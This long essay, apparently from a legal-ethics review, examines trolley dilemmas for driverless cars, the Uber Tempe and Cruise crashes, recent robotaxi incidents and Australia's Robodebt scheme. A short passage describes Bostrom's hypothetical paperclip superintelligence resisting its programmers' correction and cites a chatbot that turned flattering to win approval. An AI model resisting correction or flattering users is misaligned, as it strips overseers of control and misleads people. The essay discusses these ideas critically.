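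Geoff Keeling, whom Nyholm calls a powerful defender of the comparison, accepts that dilemma cases are unrealistic. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes no real gas exactly but helps physicists think about all of them. On this view, a dilemma shows what people value, and engineers can use that knowledge in other situations. The analogy is helpful but overstated, because ethicists cannot measure how far a crash on a wet road departs from the dilemma and correct for it, as physicists can with a real gas. Keeling's defence works better for a prohibition like Germany's, which legislators can write without predicting any particular crash, than for a formula that an engineer is supposed to apply.

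### One dilemma in twelve billion miles

Engineers often say that the choice does not come up. Andrew Chatham of Google's driverless-car project said that its cars had never had to pick between a baby stroller and a grandmother. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* quotes him and responds with a calculation. By some estimates, people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so if a dilemma arose once in every 12 billion miles, there would be 1,000 a year.

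The division is right, but the rate is made up for illustration. At one dilemma per 12 trillion miles, there would be one a year. The mileage also includes cars that people drive themselves, so the programming of driverless cars would matter in all 1,000 cases only if they did all the driving. Nobody knows the true rate. Awad and colleagues call it extremely hard to estimate even for human drivers, because those who die cannot report a dilemma and those who survive may not have noticed one. Smith notes that tens of thousands of people die each year on American roads alone, so even 1,000 cases would be few by comparison. The calculation gives good reason to doubt that the dilemma would never occur, but it doesn't show that engineers should spend much time on it.

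Freewheeling also gives a real example. On an icy country road, the writer's father had to choose between braking hard and running over a rabbit, and he hit the rabbit. Trolley cases are common if choices like this count, but this one lacks the difficulty of a dilemma case. Braking hard only risked a skid, and most people would accept the death of a rabbit to avoid that risk.

Awad and colleagues reply more convincingly that the case for a rule on dilemmas does not depend on how often they happen. Legislators often write rules for rare events, and Germany's rule for dilemmas is a few lines long.

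Himmelreich's three further objections also do not depend on dilemmas being rare. One is that dilemmas reveal less about a car that learns its behaviour from data than about one whose engineers write explicit rules about whom to spare. Roff's account shows that this is true of the engineering, but engineers still choose the rewards from which the car learns, and a court could test a learned system for age bias even if none of its code mentions age.

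Himmelreich also objects that dilemmas prompt a moral answer where a political one is needed. People who disagree about ethics share the same roads, so they need a fair way to settle on a rule, even if a philosopher would pick a different one. The German example partly supports this objection because parliament made the rule binding, but the legislators drew on a commission that had discussed dilemmas.

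Himmelreich's remaining objection is that people's intuitions about such strange cases may be poor evidence. The surveys support this, since answers shifted when Bigman and Gray added an option and when Huang changed a sentence. The Moral Machine team is right that every way of asking is biased, but that is a reason to trust all the percentages less.

### Leaving it to liability law

Casey thinks the moral debate is largely irrelevant, because companies will program their cars to minimise what they have to pay. In the case of the five teenagers, the car's choice would therefore depend on the liability rule. Suppose, for illustration, that each injury costs $1 million in compensation. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its car does, whoever was at fault. Hitting the teenagers would cost $5 million and swerving would cost $1 million for the passenger's injury, so the company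 would program the car to swerve. Now suppose that the law recognises contributory negligence, a defence under which the company owes nothing to people whose own carelessness helped to cause the accident. Hitting the teenagers would cost nothing and swerving would still cost $1 million, so the company would program the car to hit them.

Some evidence suggests that companies look to the law. Casey points out that Tesla designed its Autopilot software to tie the car's speed closely to the legal limit, and hardly anyone asked for a moral theory of speed. Companies also respond to public anger. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive, Christoph von Hugo, suggested that the company's future cars would save their occupants first. After an outcry, Mercedes disowned the remark within days. In a footnote, Casey mentions media backlash among several complications that the simple model leaves out.

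A larger difficulty is that legislators have to choose the liability rule. In Casey's example, their choice between strict liability and contributory negligence also decides whether a company profits from hitting careless teenagers. Casey accepts this and concludes that citizens, through the laws they vote for, will be the real designers of machine morality. But citizens then have to answer the moral question that liability was supposed to replace. The example also shows that dilemma cases can be useful, because it exposes an incentive that a reader of the two rules might easily miss.

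Calo agrees that courts will manage ordinary crashes but worries about cases like that of a hypothetical hybrid car designed to save fuel and allowed to experiment. The car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in a closed garage, and the exhaust kills the family. The law may struggle with this specification error because American courts normally require that a defendant could have foreseen at least the general kind of harm. In 1954, a Washington court refused to hold a demolition company liable when vibrations from its explosives led mink on a nearby farm to eat their young. Calo's example raises much the same question as Rane's Case A. It is as invented as the dilemma Calo rejects, so Calo's objection is to a badly chosen hypothetical rather than to hypotheticals in general.

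### Risk on every drive

Julian De Freitas and colleagues call the dilemmas too contrived to guide engineering or policy in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020). In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, they propose testing driverless cars directly for common sense. Examiners assume that a person who passes a driving test has the common sense to behave well in situations the test did not cover, but a driverless car should not get the same benefit of the doubt. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas Instilling Human Common Sense Aboard Autonomous Vehicles*, the car should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

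An examiner could check most of these criteria on a real road, which nobody can do with a trolley case. But the criteria can conflict. A sudden stop may be safe for a pedestrian and dangerous for the motorcyclist behind, and the word "reasonable" does not determine whose safety comes first. Somebody still has to decide that, and a simplified case is one way to find out what people think.

Himmelreich's examples of ordinary driving raise the same issue. A car approaching a crosswalk can slow to a crawl, which protects pedestrians but delays everyone else, or keep up its speed, which puts pedestrians at some risk. For a single driver this choice is a habit, but a company that makes it for every car it sells is setting a policy.

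Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, had made the general argument about trolley cases in philosophy in 2012. People very rarely choose a known victim. They drive, build and manufacture, which imposes small risks on many people whom nobody can name in advance. The difficult question is how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit, and cases whose outcomes are certain leave it out. Himmelreich reports Fried's related worry that tragic dilemmas lead people to expect ethical problems mainly in extreme situations.

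In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) reply to Fried by accepting the point about risk but arguing that it contains a dilemma. They describe a "continuous trolley problem" that arises whenever a car drives between two others. The closer it is to one of them, the more likely it is to hit that one. The total chance of a collision is lowest in the middle, but another position may lead to fewer deaths.

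Suppose an empty driverless car is travelling between a car with five occupants and a car with one, and any collision kills everyone involved. If it stays in the middle, its chance of hitting each car is 10 in a million per trip. The expected number of deaths per million trips is 10 × 5 plus 10 × 1, or 60. If it moves slightly towards the single occupant, the chances might become 8 in a million for the full car and 13 in a million for the other. Expected collisions rise from 20 to 21 per million trips, but expected deaths fall to 8 × 5 plus 13 × 1, or 53. The move makes five people safer and puts one at greater risk, even if no collision ever happens.

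Krügel and Uhl asked people in Germany to position a driverless car on a screen. On average, they moved it away from the vehicle with more people in it and gave cyclists slightly more room than car occupants. They did much the same when told to imagine themselves inside the driverless car, although leaving the middle raised their own risk. In earlier surveys where deaths were certain, people had said that cars should value everyone equally but that they would rather buy one that protected its occupants. People may be more generous when being generous only slightly raises their own risk.

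The result needs some caution because only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who began the survey answered both comprehension questions correctly and took part. It therefore reflects the views of those who understood a rather abstract task. Participants also risked nothing by moving a picture of a car. But the argument does not depend on the survey, because a car has to be somewhere in its lane, and whoever programs its position also decides how to divide the risk.

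This answers Fried only in part. Over a million trips, a small risk becomes a fairly predictable number of deaths, so a manufacturer with a large fleet is closer to the bystander at the trolley switch than any single driver is. But the manufacturer does not know who will die, and it can change the total risk as well as how it is divided, for example by lowering the speed or fitting better sensors, which the bystander cannot do. German law may already apply to some of these choices, because the 2021 provision covers endangering lives as well as taking them. A lawyer could ask whether giving cyclists extra room weighs lives by a personal characteristic or merely responds to a type of vehicle.

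### What is left of the dilemma

Nyholm concludes that comparing trolleys and cars is almost certain to be useful. Either the comparison bears directly on how cars should behave, or listing the ways in which it fails will show what matters instead. The second half of this argument is weak because it could be used to defend almost any bad comparison, but the list of differences is good. Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen note that everyone on the trolley tracks is usually equally innocent, whereas in traffic one person has often created the danger and may have less claim to protection. People also ask about responsibility immediately after a real crash, while teachers tell students to ignore who would go to prison for diverting the trolley.

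The dilemma has clarified an important question for lawyers, whether a machine may treat some people's lives as worth more than others'. Germany decided that it may not, at least on the basis of personal characteristics, without waiting for a crash. The dilemma is much less useful for understanding how the danger arose, because it starts when the danger can no longer be avoided. Nyholm quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who borrowed an example from the novelist Dorothy Allison. When asked whom to save if there is only one lifeboat, Allison wanted to know why nobody had provided more. Similarly, the Moral Machine's scenario starts with sudden brake failure, and the researchers did not ask users who should have checked the brakes.

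## What went wrong in real driverless-car crashes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a point with no crosswalk. The SUV had working brakes but was traveling at 39 mph when it hit her. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

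The cause of the Uber crash that Rane linked to Case A is much clearer than Rane suggested. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its investigators obtained the software's records for the report.

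### The last 5.6 seconds

Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected an object, and the software labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The software then predicted where the object would go and used that prediction to plan the car's route. It based the prediction on the object's past positions and on a goal that came with the label. For example, it gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions and started the prediction again.

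| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph, about 350 feet away |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between the two paths above | Continued |
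| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez took the wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. Her past positions would have shown that she was heading for the SUV's lane, but each time the software gave her a new label, it could no longer use them. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the adjacent lane, parallel to the SUV.

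Rane's guess that the system might never have learned that jaywalkers exist was nearly right. Uber had not programmed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still have predicted that Herzberg was crossing if it had labelled her a pedestrian for long enough to track her movement, but it never labelled her a pedestrian.

The one-second wait that began 1.2 seconds before impact was deliberate. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take very abrupt braking or braking harder than about 0.7 times the force of gravity. In an emergency, the software waited a second before braking while it checked that the hazard was real, and it did not alert the operator. After that second, the car braked if it could still prevent the crash within Uber's limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually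 rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

Dilemma cases start at this point. Uber had a rule for it, and the rule amounted to leaving the matter to the human.

### What Uber had decided beforehand

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators for these encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies, but it did not prepare the software in the same way.

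Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second wait because it worried about false alarms that would make the car brake violently for nothing. The NTSB accepted that a pause might be technically reasonable in an unfinished system, but objected to combining it with software that would not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites press reports that suggest another motive. In November 2017 managers reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later Uber removed emergency braking from the software. Both accounts may be true, since braking for nothing is uncomfortable as well as dangerous. But Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that same month, so any concern about comfort was mostly for future customers.

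The SUV also came from the factory with its own automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its brake switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British safety organisation, tested the same car model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

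The car could have avoided hitting Herzberg by slowing down, without stopping completely. Macrae cites a police calculation that she was 2.1 feet from safety, and in Volvo's simulations, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. Engineers could also solve the technical conflict between Uber's and Volvo's systems. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system would take priority.

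The operator was the remaining safeguard. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars, and provided a tablet to make the recording easier. Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

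The NTSB treats Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seldom fails. This effect is well documented but fits the case imperfectly. According to press reports collected by Macrae, human operators intervened in Uber's cars once every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash, a record that gave them little reason to stop checking. On Vasquez's own trip, however, the software had just driven for 19 minutes without her having to intervene. Her streaming account was also playing a television show throughout the trip, which suggests that her distraction was as much a choice as a lapse.

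The company had reason to expect this. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people and had no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, with no experience in that field.

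### Who answered for it

According to *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019), Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. A settlement does not decide who was at fault. Herzberg's husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe over a brick path on the median, which they said encouraged people to cross there. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. The city later replaced the path with rocks.

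The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the criminal case to another county. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the corporation. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who doubted that prudent cars would often face trolley choices, told Wamsley that the letter did not exonerate Uber and gave little indication of how later cases would go.

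Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Her lawyers said the television show was playing on one phone while she read work messages on another. They argued Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

The NTSB's ranking of causes resembles this outcome, although the agency does not decide liability. It named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there (possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement), and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Federal law bars NTSB accident reports from civil suits for damages, so a jury deciding what Uber owed could not have seen these findings.

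Most of Huang's respondents held the company that created the software partly responsible. In Tempe, the courts punished the operator, and Huang's story had no operator. Hypotheticals about driverless cars usually leave out the employee whom a company pays to watch the car, so they also leave out the question of how much blame a company can shift by hiring one.

### Twenty-four patterns from one crash

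Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, gathered 48 public documents about the crash, including NTSB files, Uber's own safety reviews and press investigations. He labelled every relevant factor in them, compared the labels and merged them into broader ones. This produced 24 patterns of risk in five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to learn) and cultural.

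The epistemic and cultural groups add the most to the NTSB's account. Under "learning lag", Macrae describes reports that Uber took days to review serious near misses, including one when a test car drove on the pavement. Under "concern quashing", he notes that employees had no authority to halt testing if they thought the cars unsafe. "Performative production" means pursuing a number that looks good in public, in this case miles driven autonomously. Uber later acknowledged that this measure could create "perverse incentives", and the measure reportedly contributed to the decision to put one operator in each car instead of two.

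Some of the 24 patterns overlap. The one-second wait before braking appears as an example of several, including "disruption amplifiers", "sensitivity smoothing" and "invisible automation", which partly describe the same decision in different ways. Much of the cultural evidence comes from journalists' interviews with current and former staff. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on a single case. A researcher who works backwards from a disaster will also find weaknesses shared by companies that have had no fatal crashes.

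The list is still useful for comparison with the Moral Machine. Macrae's 24 patterns are all about the system, the company and its regulators, while nearly all of the Moral Machine's factors were facts about the possible victims.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet while she was pinned underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

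The Cruise robotaxi's software detected a person but misread the crash as a side-impact collision, according to Fortune (2024). Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software was also wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

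Cruise had programmed the pull-over as a safety measure. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, that an automated car should reach when something has gone wrong. Pulling over makes sense after many collisions, but here the car was already stationary. The failure was partly one of perception and partly a specification error, because the design let the car move off without first locating the person it had just hit.

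The first impact partly resembles a trolley case, since the woman landed in front of the car without warning, but the published accounts mention nobody else the car might have hit instead. The dragging involved no dilemma, because staying still would have spared her the second set of injuries without harming anyone else.

Cruise then failed to tell regulators clearly what had happened. Its remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, Koopman writes, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. In meetings with regulators and other officials, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it aloud. Technical problems kept some regulators from seeing that part of the video, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October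 2023 collision*.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. That finding warrants some caution because, as Smith (2024) points out, Cruise and GM were both clients of the firm, and it documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

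According to Cruise, California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a press report that the company also paid the woman more than $8 million.

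The Californian regulators had to get the facts from the company whose conduct they were judging, whereas a reader of a dilemma case is given all the facts at the start. Much of the scandal was about what the company told them. A legal scholar could easily write a hypothetical about this by keeping the crash the same and varying only what the company's staff knew and said the next morning.

### Robotaxi failures in 2025 and 2026

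By 2026 robotaxis were carrying passengers in several American cities, and the recorded failures had become more varied. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, at least nine of which concern robotaxis.

In four of the entries, a car went somewhere it should not have. A robotaxi from Waymo, a sister company of Google, reportedly entered light-rail tracks in Phoenix in January 2026, and its passenger got out. In April other Waymo cars reportedly drove into closed construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California, and one entered a flooded road in San Antonio, where the water swept it into a waterway. In August 2025 a car from Zoox, owned by Amazon, crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. In each case the car failed to recognise a place to avoid. None of the entries describes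 a choice between victims, and staying out of these places would not have meant sacrificing anyone.

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. As in Fallon's story of the ambulance at the park gate, the person at risk was a patient waiting elsewhere. The car was not choosing between people in front of it, and a dilemma limited to those people would leave the patient out.

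Three entries involve people who were hit or allegedly hurt. Two Waymo cars allegedly contributed to a crash that injured a cyclist in a San Francisco bike lane in February 2025. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended Hellobike's robotaxi service after one of its vehicles struck two pedestrians that December. In January 2026, a Zoox car reportedly hit an open car door in San Francisco, allegedly injuring a street worker. In the remaining entry, a Waymo car reportedly caught fire after driving over a firework on 4 July 2026. Again, no entry mentions a choice between victims, although a one-line title could easily omit one. The Zhuzhou crash is the most worth checking because the vehicle struck two people.

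In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. American traffic laws generally require drivers to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. The cars only had to wait, so this case involved no dilemma either.

### Looking for a real dilemma

Crashes that make the news may not be typical. The NTSB summarised all 37 crashes and other incidents that Uber had recorded with its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 of them and sideswiped it in eight. In two, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. In one, the test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane.

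The last of the 37 crashes comes closest to a dilemma. An oncoming vehicle had entered the test car's lane, so the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. This was a choice between two collisions, but a human made it, and few people would find it hard.

With Tempe, the Cruise crash and the nine robotaxi entries, the total is 48 events, none with a recorded choice between victims. This only weakly supports the engineers who say that the choice seldom comes up, because the summaries are brief and, as Awad and colleagues warned, a dilemma can go unnoticed. The 48 events are also not a random sample, and even if they were, finding no such choice among them would be compatible with one occurring in about one in sixteen events.

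The record does contain a trade-off between people, but it arose when engineers designed the software. Braking hard at every possible hazard protects pedestrians but endangers drivers behind, while waiting a second to be sure shifts the risk to the pedestrians. Uber's 25 rear-end collisions suggest that the danger to drivers behind was real, although the NTSB's summary does not show how many followed sudden braking. The trade-off resembles Krügel and Uhl's continuous trolley problem, except that it depends on when the car brakes rather than on its position in the lane.

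Uber may have overestimated how hard it was to trade off prompt braking against false alarms. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second wait and allowed hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable, and it reported no increase in false alarms. But these tests were on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, whereas the cars in Tempe had driven at up to 45 mph, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

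### Failures and crash rates

These cases do not show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. That comparison requires the number of miles driven, which a list of incidents does not include. Atherton also warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the database's editors happened to be researching, and gives the autonomous-vehicle cases as one example.

Waymo has published comparisons in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The company has an interest in the result, and the comparisons depend on an estimate of how often people crash, which is hard to make because drivers leave many minor collisions unreported. Such comparisons are still the right kind of evidence for deciding whether to allow robotaxis on the road, and neither a trolley case nor the Tempe crash can replace them.

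A good average safety record would not excuse a particular design. Cruise's cars could have been safer than human drivers overall and still have needed a better rule for what to do after hitting someone. Courts usually have to judge the particular design, which requires the kind of detail the NTSB collected in Tempe.

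## The machine that enforces rules literally, and Australia's Robodebt scheme

Cruise's robotaxi pulled over after a collision, as it was designed to do, even though a woman was underneath it. A familiar hypothetical extends this behavior to an enforcer that applies every rule exactly as written, without making exceptions or considering the rule's purpose. Such an enforcer would apply the ban on vehicles in Hart's park even to an ambulance.

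The hypothetical shows how much ordinary law depends on people not enforcing all of it. Woodrow Hartzog, an American law professor quoted in Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops* (2014), says the people who wrote speed limits assumed police would use some discretion. That discretion is hard to program. Software could ticket one speeder in four, but somebody would have to explain to a bereaved family why the driver who killed their relative had not got a ticket. Automation could also make some laws impossible to break, and Hartzog and his co-authors point out that breaking the law is sometimes necessary for social change.

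The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme version of this idea in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake in designing its goals, and all it wants is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

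Bostrom argues that the system would also resist correction, because it would judge each option by how well that option serves its current goal. If programmers replaced that goal with a better one, there would be fewer paperclips, so the system would try to stop them. Bostrom limits the argument to systems with a single, clearly identified top goal, which human beings may not have.

The literal enforcer follows a rule that tells it what to do, while the maximiser has a goal and can choose the means. But both are specification errors, and milder versions already exist, such as the chatbot that became flattering because its training rewarded users' approval. Bostrom suggests that people could avoid defining every goal in detail by asking a superintelligence to work out what they intended. Bostrom also warns against predicting superintelligence from the history of other technologies, so welfare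 programs and traffic cameras can't confirm or refute the paperclip story, though they can be evidence about the literal enforcer.

### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

A speed limit seems like the easiest law for a machine to enforce, since both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. Speeding is also a strict liability offence, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains, so a court does not ask what the driver knew or intended. This avoids the questions about guilty minds that come up with Hallevy's robot.

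Lisa Shay, Hartzog and two colleagues tested this assumption in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper on the programme of a 2013 Stanford conference (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). They used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. One group had to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. The third received a written, lawyer-reviewed specification for the program.

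The programs issued anywhere from zero tickets for this single drive to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Those written to enforce the letter of the law tended to issue far more tickets than those written to enforce its intent. The specification reduced but did not eliminate the differences among the third group's programs.

Much of the variation came from how the programmers counted offences, which traffic law had never needed to specify. A police officer with a speed gun takes a single reading, but the sensor took them continuously. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that the programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or whether a run of them counted as one. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and the driver is slightly over the limit for ten minutes. One programmer's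 code would issue 600 tickets and another's would issue one, and both programmers could say they had followed the text. The hypothetical assumes that a rule has one literal application, but even this speed limit had more than one.

A more recent experiment looked at how programmers come to make such choices. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, gave 15 teams of students an extract from American bankruptcy law and asked each team to build a tool that would tell members of the public how the law applied to them. The extract covers debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans, which bankruptcy does not normally cancel. One person can have all three, so the tool has to check each separately. Only two of the 15 tools did. Some stopped asking questions once the user mentioned child support, and several teams believed that a fraudster could have the debt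 cancelled by enrolling in school.

Legal training helped less than one would expect. Five of the six teams with an upper-level law student got the structure wrong, as did eight of the nine teams without one. The law students mostly understood the statute, but they explained it in outlines and flowcharts that left out cases or did not show where a line of questions ended. The extract also lets people escape a student loan if repaying would cause "undue hardship", a phrase that courts interpret case by case. Five of the six teams with law students turned the courts' standards into stricter, more definite tests that suited a computer, so their tools made the law look harsher than it is.

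Fifteen student teams are a small sample, and professionals with more time might do better. But the participants were trying to get the law right, whereas Robodebt officials had legal advice that their formula was wrong.

### How a year's pay became a debt

Robodebt is the nickname of a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

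Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's figures from employers, however, may cover a whole year. The department had long compared the two sets of records, but staff used mismatches only to decide which files to investigate. Each year they picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked the employers for details.

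Under Robodebt, the tax office's figure became the main evidence. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the mismatch or agreed that the figure was right, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the entire financial year.

Suppose a woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other half. She claims a benefit only while she is out of work. For simplicity, assume the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. (All sums are in Australian dollars.) Her pay for the year is 13 × $1,500, or $19,500, which the software divides by 26 to get an average of $750 a fortnight.

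| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $1,500 | $0 |
| Pay after averaging | $750 | $750 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged pay | None claimed | $300 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $300 |

She seems to owe 13 × $300, or $3,900, and the department could add a 10% penalty of $390. Yet she declared every dollar and received exactly what the law allowed. The total of $19,500 is correct, but she did not earn $750 in any fortnight.

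If her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread her pay over the 13 fortnights she worked, giving $1,500 for each and no debt. But employers did not have to report any period more precise than the financial year.

Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the year, but many people on benefits do not, according to an expert report for the commission summarised in Austaxpolicy. Students are especially at risk because Australia's tax year and academic year do not coincide. Averaging produced debts for the fortnights when people earned little or nothing, which are the fortnights the benefit exists to cover.

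### Proving that you owe nothing

Recipients now had to show that they did not owe a debt, sometimes for a period five years in the past, whereas previously the department had to establish that a debt existed. At least when the scheme began, the department's website told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

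The department also made it hard to ask for help. Its staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many former recipients had moved house and never saw the letters. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that most people would not respond and that averaging would follow.

Replying could be just as costly. Some people logged on, saw the right employer and the right annual total, and confirmed them. Nobody had warned them that the software would average the total and raise a debt. By late January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

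In September 2016 the department expanded the scheme from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. It had not tested the screens with users. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name differed between records. Fixing these ordinary bugs would not have made income averaging lawful.

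### Five years of legal warnings

| When | What lawyers or tribunals said | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not fit the law | Prepared a proposal for Cabinet in early 2015 that did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
| 2017 | One of that department's lawyers called averaging acceptable as a last resort, citing no statute or case | Gave this advice, but at first not the 2014 advice, to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government |
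| During the scheme | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Corrected the individual cases, did not appeal and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A private law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Never had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for one claimant's debt | Recalculated the debt to nil in the hope of ending the court case |
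| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged income was not enough without further evidence | Announced in November that they would stop raising debts on averaged income alone |

The tribunal did not publish its decisions at this level, so winning an appeal did little for others with the same kind of debt. Llewellyn's warning that litigated cases are a poor sample of disputes applies here because officials could keep the strongest cases from producing a public ruling by conceding them one at a time. The Federal Court did not declare averaging insufficient until November 2019, in a second case that the government had agreed to settle.

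In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister to explain how averaging produced false debts. Newspapers published many examples that Christmas, including a report of a young man's suicide. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Instead, ministers insisted that the system had not changed.

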